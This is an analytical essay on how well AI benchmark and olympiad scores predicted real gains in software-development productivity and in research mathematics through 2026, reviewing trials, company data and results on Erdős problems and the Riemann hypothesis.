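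Other problems could bias the comparison in different directions. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. If developers tend to abandon the slowest of these tasks, working without AI looks faster than it is. Developers who did other things while an agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed with and without AI, so the times weren't always for the same work.

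METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. The same selection may have affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls not submitting large open-ended tasks, or tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The early slowdown may therefore have been somewhat smaller across all the developers' work than on the tasks they submitted.

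### More pull requests at Microsoft

Companies can observe far more developers than a trial can recruit, but they usually can't randomly assign who uses AI. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft engineers after the company rolled out two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, in January 2026. They used data from colleagues who had never adopted either tool to estimate how many pull requests engineers who used an agent in the first week would have merged without it. Over nearly four months, these early adopters merged 24% more than estimated (interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

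The researchers repeated the calculation with a pretend rollout three months earlier and found no effect (−1.1%), which suggests that the two groups had been following similar trends. This check can't rule out that the most enthusiastic adopters also began busier projects in January. In a second analysis, engineers merged 50% more in weeks when they used an agent on five or more days than in weeks without one. But in a week with few meetings and a lot of code to write, an engineer would both use an agent on more days and merge more, and the researchers don't claim that the agents caused the whole difference.

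The number of merged pull requests also rises if people split the same work into smaller pieces. The researchers acknowledge this, as well as the fact that their employer sells AI tools and owns GitHub. On the other hand, the engineers already had older AI tools in their editors, so the 24% gain is relative to using those tools, not to working without AI.

In describing a survey of AI users, METR (2026) separates gains in speed from gains in value, because people with AI do extra tasks that are quick with it but wouldn't otherwise have been worth doing. For example, a developer who uses AI to build ten small tools in a day may be working ten times as fast, but if nobody had asked for those tools, the value of the work may have risen by less than that.

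### When developers lost the better model

In June 2026 a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, and access returned 19 days later. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the interruption as a natural experiment. Most of the affected developers switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of them on GitHub and compared the changes in their results with those of 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable.

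Access to Fable raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades, after which the same developers' merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Across six upgrades, the number of pull requests merged per week rose by 2.4% compared with developers who hadn't switched (−4.9% to +10.2%).

Before Fable's release, the affected developers were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week, so the merge rate had little room to rise. A model that halved the unmerged share would have added only about 3.7 points, which the suspension data don't rule out. The upgrade data do, but developers abandon some pull requests for reasons that no model can fix.

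In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Merging therefore shows mainly that the author was satisfied, which is a much easier test to pass than the maintainers' reviews in METR's study. This difference helps explain why acceptance rates for AI-written code vary so much between studies. Hua could also only use pull requests that named the model, which made up about 1% of the merged pull requests made with Claude Code.

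Neither measure directly shows how long the work took. A developer who finished the same pull requests in half the time and then stopped working would look no more productive. The title of Hua's paper is therefore too strong, since even the weekly count is compatible with a gain of 10%. But the results do make it unlikely that a lead of 10 points on SWE-bench Pro produces a large increase in finished work.

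Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. In an Anthropic survey that Hua cites, more than half of 132 engineers and researchers said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work. If people don't delegate the hard problems, a model's new ability to solve them can't help much.

### A task hard enough to show a difference

METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

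In the pilot, nobody could withhold a task, and there was always room for a better result, unlike in Hua's data, where nearly everything got merged. The gap between the models was also larger than in Hua's data. But the pilot used one task with a single number to improve, which suits AI better than a vague request from a colleague. It also compared one model with another, so it can't show how either compares with no AI.

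### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI might speed up an organisation more or less than it speeds up an individual developer. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

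The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump in spring 2026 with no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change depends partly on unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

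Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 2, then by that guess Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 without the extra help from AI.

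METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic could remove any confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. The index also can't be an independent check on benchmark scores, because it is calculated from them. It would still have risen faster if Anthropic had become better at raising scores without making its models more useful.

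The assessment is still stronger evidence than Anthropic's surveys of its staff. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that one such survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and wording and partly because people struggle to answer these questions accurately. The developers in the 2025 trial couldn't tell whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

The amount of code written is also a poor measure of how much faster work gets done. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, discusses an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. If half the work on a research project is coding, and each project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the number of projects, and with it the amount of code. An eightfold rise would have to mean that people are writing much more code per project, including code that wouldn't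 have been worth writing before.

### How long a task can a model do?

METR's time horizons try to give scores a more practical unit. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the probability of success, *p*, is 50%. METR estimated *h* at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time was only 1 hour and 10 minutes. These two estimates imply that *b* is about 0.6 and that the model would succeed on roughly 91% of 15-minute tasks.

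A pass rate mixes short and long tasks into one number, and it eventually saturates. A horizon can keep rising as long as testers can find longer tasks. It would also have been a better warning in early 2025. METR later put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on SWE-bench tasks at about half an hour, while the trial's tasks took people two hours, a mismatch that a score of 70% did not show.

The usual method of measuring time horizons counts a task as done if it passes an automatic check, and the horizons were far shorter when METR had maintainers judge the patches. Human completion times are also uncertain, since someone new to a project may need several times as long as its maintainer. Long tasks are expensive to create and time, so there are few tasks near the time horizons of the best models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving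 rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

A 12-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model runs or how many hours it saves. It also leaves out the time a person spends giving instructions and checking the result.

### Has the gap narrowed?

AI tools probably do now save time or increase output. The second trial, the Microsoft data, the fixed task and the assessment of Anthropic all suggest this, though they have different weaknesses, and none supports a general slowdown like the one in early 2025. The returning developers provide the closest thing to a direct comparison. The estimate of their speed with AI moved from clearly slower to probably faster within a year, before any of the models that score 95% on SWE-bench Verified existed.

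The size of the gain is much less certain. The largest estimates, 1.8 and 1.9 times, come from the work most like a benchmark, which has a clear goal and a number to improve. The gains look smaller in everyday software work, with about 24% more pull requests at Microsoft and no detectable change when developers switched between recent models. These studies compare different things, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits Hua's explanation that ordinary work often doesn't need the newest model's extra ability.

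Once scores are high, raising *p* further can also save only a little more time. If instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its work take 20 minutes on a one-hour task, the expected time with AI is 38 minutes when *p* is 70% and 23 minutes when it is 95%. Even with a perfect model, the task would take 20 minutes. Further savings have to come from less checking or from handing over longer tasks, and both depend on how far people can trust the result. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Such models can still save an employee time, but somebody has to check what they produce.

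## Did olympiad success foretell success in research mathematics?

Research problems can help to show whether a system with a high IMO score is good at mathematics in general. By the end of 2026, AI had helped to settle several famous research problems, although in 2025 there were good reasons to expect it to do badly on such problems. It was hard to predict from olympiad scores which systems would do this, or when.

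### Why contest skill might not carry over

An IMO contestant has 90 minutes per problem on average, knows that a solution exists, needs little theory to find it, and can practise on a large archive of old problems. Liu (2026) compares this with chess in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. In research, a conjecture may be false, or may need theory that nobody has developed yet. A method that settled one problem often doesn't help with the next, and it is hard to tell whether a partial result is progress. Published papers contain finished proofs but not the failed attempts behind them, so a model can't easily learn from them how people search for proofs.

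A longer proof also has more steps that can go wrong. If each step has an independent 99% chance of being right, a 20-step proof is right 82% of the time, but a 1,000-step proof is right only about 0.004% of the time. A system could therefore excel at olympiads and almost always fail at long proofs, even if it is equally reliable at each step of both.

Besides finding proofs, research mathematicians have to work out what to prove, whereas olympiad contestants are told. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) cites the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate result than to prove it.

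Junehyuk Jung, a professor at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, was much more optimistic. In July 2025 he said that mathematicians were less than a year from using AI to solve open research problems, according to Reuters' *Google and OpenAI’s AI models win milestone gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*. He reasoned that a system able to solve hard problems in ordinary language could work with mathematicians. He doesn't seem to have said how important the problems had to be, and their importance mattered a good deal when the first results arrived.

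### The first Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, some famous and some nearly forgotten. The mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them on a website, where "open" means roughly that somebody has searched for a published solution and not found one. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten open problems, but all ten solutions had already been published.

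The solution to Problem 728 was a better result. The problem is to determine how large a + b − n can be if a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved a tightened version, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, translated the proof into Lean. The Decoder reports that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said the AI had solved it "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback. But *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the strategy as closely related to earlier divisibility results.

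Google DeepMind had already tried a whole list of problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran a research agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems marked open in December 2025. Jung was one of the researchers. Aletheia uses Gemini Deep Think to write proofs and check them in ordinary language, and it returned 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded them. They found 12 too ambiguous to mark, and divided the rest as follows:

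| Verdict | Proofs |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended | 50 |
| Correct, but the solution was already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

Two of the four new solutions answered only one part of a multi-part problem. The researchers judged that none was enough for a research paper by itself. They attributed the successes to the problems being obscure rather than difficult.

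The number of new solutions was once nine. It fell because people kept finding earlier solutions, not because the proofs were wrong, and searching for them took longer than checking the mathematics. A version of Deep Think had given complete proofs for five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. That score did not predict how much human work its successor's output would need on open problems, where nearly two-thirds of the proofs that passed the successor's own check were fundamentally flawed.

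### Problem 397

One of the nine rediscoveries was Problem 397. Write C(x) for the number of ways to choose *x* things from 2*x*, so C(2) = 6 and C(3) = 20. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many ways to make two equal products of such numbers without using the same *x* twice. Aletheia found that for every whole number *k* from 3 upwards,

C(k) · C(2k − 2) · C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) · C(2k) · C(8k² − 8k + 1)

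so there are infinitely many. For *k* = 3 this becomes C(3) · C(4) · C(50) = C(2) · C(6) · C(49). It is easy to check without working out the two huge numbers, because C(x)/C(x − 1) = 2(2x − 1)/x. This makes C(50)/C(49) equal to 99/25. The other four numbers give (20 × 70)/(6 × 924) = 25/99, which cancels it exactly.

In January Neel Somani got the same family of solutions from GPT-5.2 Pro. Aristotle formalized the proof in Lean, Tao accepted it, and eWeek's *GPT-5.2 Just Solved a 30-Year Math Problem* called the result a milestone. It later emerged that China had used essentially the same question in its 2012 test to choose an IMO team, and one poster on an olympiad forum had called it "too easy". Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 397* reports that someone had also asked about it on MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, where Elkies gave a different construction.

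So the same question was both a contest exercise and an open research problem. It counted as research because nobody had connected the two, and solving it took only contest skill. Some open problems are like this, and a system trained on olympiads should be able to solve them. But such successes are little evidence of how the system would do on problems that experts have tried hard to solve.

Lean couldn't have caught the mistake, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new. Feng and colleagues searched the record of Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that it had looked up the answer. They couldn't rule out that the model had learned the solution in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism".

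### Lemmas that someone had already proved

First Proof tests AI models on problems that people have already solved but that are new to the models. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas (smaller results used on the way to a theorem) from their own research, without the proofs. Liu reports that expert review found about five of an internal OpenAI model's proofs correct, and that a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's proofs.

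Aletheia solved six of ten lemmas, but two months earlier it had contributed something new on only four of 700 Erdős problems. The comparison is rough because the Erdős list includes some extremely hard problems. It still supports the sceptics' point that a problem with a known short proof is very different from one that may not have any.

The organisers ran four AI systems themselves for the second round, with results in June. Thirty expert referees reviewed 39 submissions, two or three referees to each, without knowing who had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. According to Nature, this was the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. But people had again chosen the questions and knew that each had a manageable answer.

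### Famous problems fall

The results from May onwards are harder to dismiss. The table is based mainly on Liu's account.

| Date in 2026 | Result | AI system | Human part | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Internal OpenAI model | Unclear | Nine mathematicians verified and explained it |
| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Claude Fable 5 | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with it | Isabelle, another proof-checking program, within a day |
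| 1 August | Results on ten open problems | OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased | Disputed | Lean, for all ten |
| 12 August | Hadamard matrices of twelve missing sizes | Claude | Three people worked with it | Comparing the rows of each matrix is enough |
| 23 August | A complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere | Internal version of Claude | Alpöge directed it | Lean, plus a mathematician's written explanation |
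| November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Claude | Alpöge guided the approach | Lean, with several independent checkers |

Erdős's unit distance conjecture says that, among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only barely faster than *n*. OpenAI's model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements with far more such pairs, and Liu writes that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal. Bloom had earlier criticised the use of Erdős problems to measure AI progress, but he and Adamczewski count this among the results that mark a "watershed moment".

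Jung's forecast was therefore right. Even if the January results were too easy to count, the unit distance result came ten months after he spoke. Not every good result needed a professional mathematician. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how an amateur named Price got a solution to another Erdős problem from a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro, apparently by a method that was new for problems of its kind.

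Several of these results were refutations, and a counterexample can be much easier to check than a long proof. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, implies that a certain kind of polynomial map never sends two points to the same place. To refute it, Alpöge only had to give a formula and two points. Sceptics who worried about thousand-step proofs could fairly say that this didn't test their argument. Experts care most about the two-dimensional case of the conjecture, which the counterexample leaves open.

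Lean confirmed the proofs of the ten August results, but credit for them is in doubt because researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas came from their own unpublished work.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that a standard formula for the number of primes up to *x* is never wrong by much more than √x · log x. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had found a lesser result in the attempt. Alpöge released a proof on 20 November.

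*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Alpöge's own account of the work. Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, then found a suitable setting for the real problem, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers about six weeks, from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to an extension of the proof on 16 November. His account doesn't show whether Claude would have found the proof without him or with a less expert partner.

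The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than people have ever written in the language (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). To trust it, mathematicians needed to know that it proves the right statement and that every step is valid. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches the Mathlib statement exactly (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

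Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the steps by compiling all 175,187 parts of the proof without an error, and found that it assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Checkers written independently by other people also accepted the proof, so a bug in one checker is very unlikely to have let a false proof through.

Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but have yet to learn much about why. Alpöge's attempt to write the proof in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. He expects others to simplify the argument greatly. The sceptics were wrong that AI couldn't manage long proofs, but they had a stronger case in saying that research also involves understanding.

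### Full marks at the IMO, none on 68 open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom repeat Tao's complaint about results like these: "Successes are announced and failures are not." OpenAI gave some idea of the failures in October, when it released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. About half were unverified at release, and OpenAI withdrew three within days because of a sign error.

For a controlled test, Bloom picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. All the models ran in the same scaffold, and each got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300, 72 hours and no human help.

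A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. The other four models (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) settled none.

Yet Claude Fable 5 had scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 IMO problems in Hasan and colleagues' runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 40 or 42 depending on the scaffold. The test is harsh, because a model might find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, and because earlier AI systems had already removed some of the easier problems from the list. Even so, the results show that a perfect olympiad score does not guarantee success in research mathematics.

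GPT-6 Astra settled only two conjectures, but its lead over the other four models probably wasn't luck. In further runs, it settled one of the two in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300. If the other models had each had a 50% chance of settling each conjecture, the probability of all eight of their attempts failing would have been about 1 in 256.

Spending more on computing helped a little. After more than $220,000, GPT-6 Astra had settled five of the 68 problems, including one that Erdős posed in 1931. It made two to five attempts at each of 56 others and settled none of them.

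### Three explanations

One explanation is that contest skill carries over to research. Problem 397 and the other short Erdős solutions fit this explanation well. The 68 conjectures fit it less well, because models with nearly equal olympiad scores performed differently on them. But the IMO may be too easy to reveal a difference in skill that also matters in research.

Another possible explanation is that models improved in general, and both contest and research results reflected this. OpenAI's 2025 IMO system was an experimental general-purpose model. Dekoninck and colleagues report that the best score on their research-based benchmarks rose from just under 20% to 80.6% in a year. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, the scaffold stayed the same and only the newest model succeeded, so a better model evidently made a difference by itself.

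The third is that research needed methods that contests didn't, such as agents that work for days and formal checking. The earlier arithmetic shows why checking could matter so much. If a system can test each step and retry the ones that fail, a 1,000-step proof takes about 1,010 attempts at steps on average, instead of being almost impossible. Liu gives examples in which the same or a similar model did better inside an agent:

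| Problem | Model alone | Model in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A question about algebraic groups | GPT-5.5 Pro: wrong proof | GPT-5.5: correct proof in 44 minutes |
| A question about matroids, in combinatorics | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra: incomplete | GPT-5.6 Sol: counterexample in about 5 hours |
| A new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture | GPT-6 Astra with expert guidance: no solution | GPT-6 Astra: proof in 20 hours |

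Liu helped build these agents and chose the examples, and the agents may have used far more computing power. Price needed only one prompt, and Adamczewski and Bloom cite a test on other open conjectures in which a more elaborate agent did no better than a basic one.

General improvement seems to explain the most. Contest skill is enough to explain many of the January results, and formal checking was probably necessary for the Riemann hypothesis, because no one could have refereed 250,000 pages. But these explanations overlap, since developers also train their models on contest problems and with proof checkers.

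An experiment could test whether contest skill carries over to research or whether general improvement explains success at both. NVIDIA has released both the general version of its Nemotron model and the versions it trained further on olympiad-style proofs. Someone could test them all on the same new research lemmas, with the same scaffold and budget. If the olympiad training helps as much on the lemmas as on contest problems, contest skill carries over. If it helps only on contests, general improvement is the better explanation. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

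Researchers could test the third explanation by comparing a 2025 model that uses the best agent of late 2026 with a late-2026 model that uses no agent, giving both the same budget. If the older model did better, the new methods would account for most of the improvement.

### What the contest scores missed

Contest scores were a poor guide to when AI systems would succeed in research mathematics. Both gold-level systems failed the hardest problem at the 2025 IMO, and ten months later an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that had stood for about 80 years. In July 2026, the month of the first perfect IMO scores, the Metaculus forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s, and a week before Alpöge's announcement it was 2035. Claude failed at the problem in August and solved it with Alpöge in November. IMO scores could not have shown this change, because the best models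 already had full marks.

They also don't show whether AI can choose good questions, because people had posed every problem in the table of results above. The closest exception is the lesser result that Claude found in August, which nobody had asked for. But it came out of an attempt on Riemann's question, so it is weak evidence that AI can find good questions on its own.
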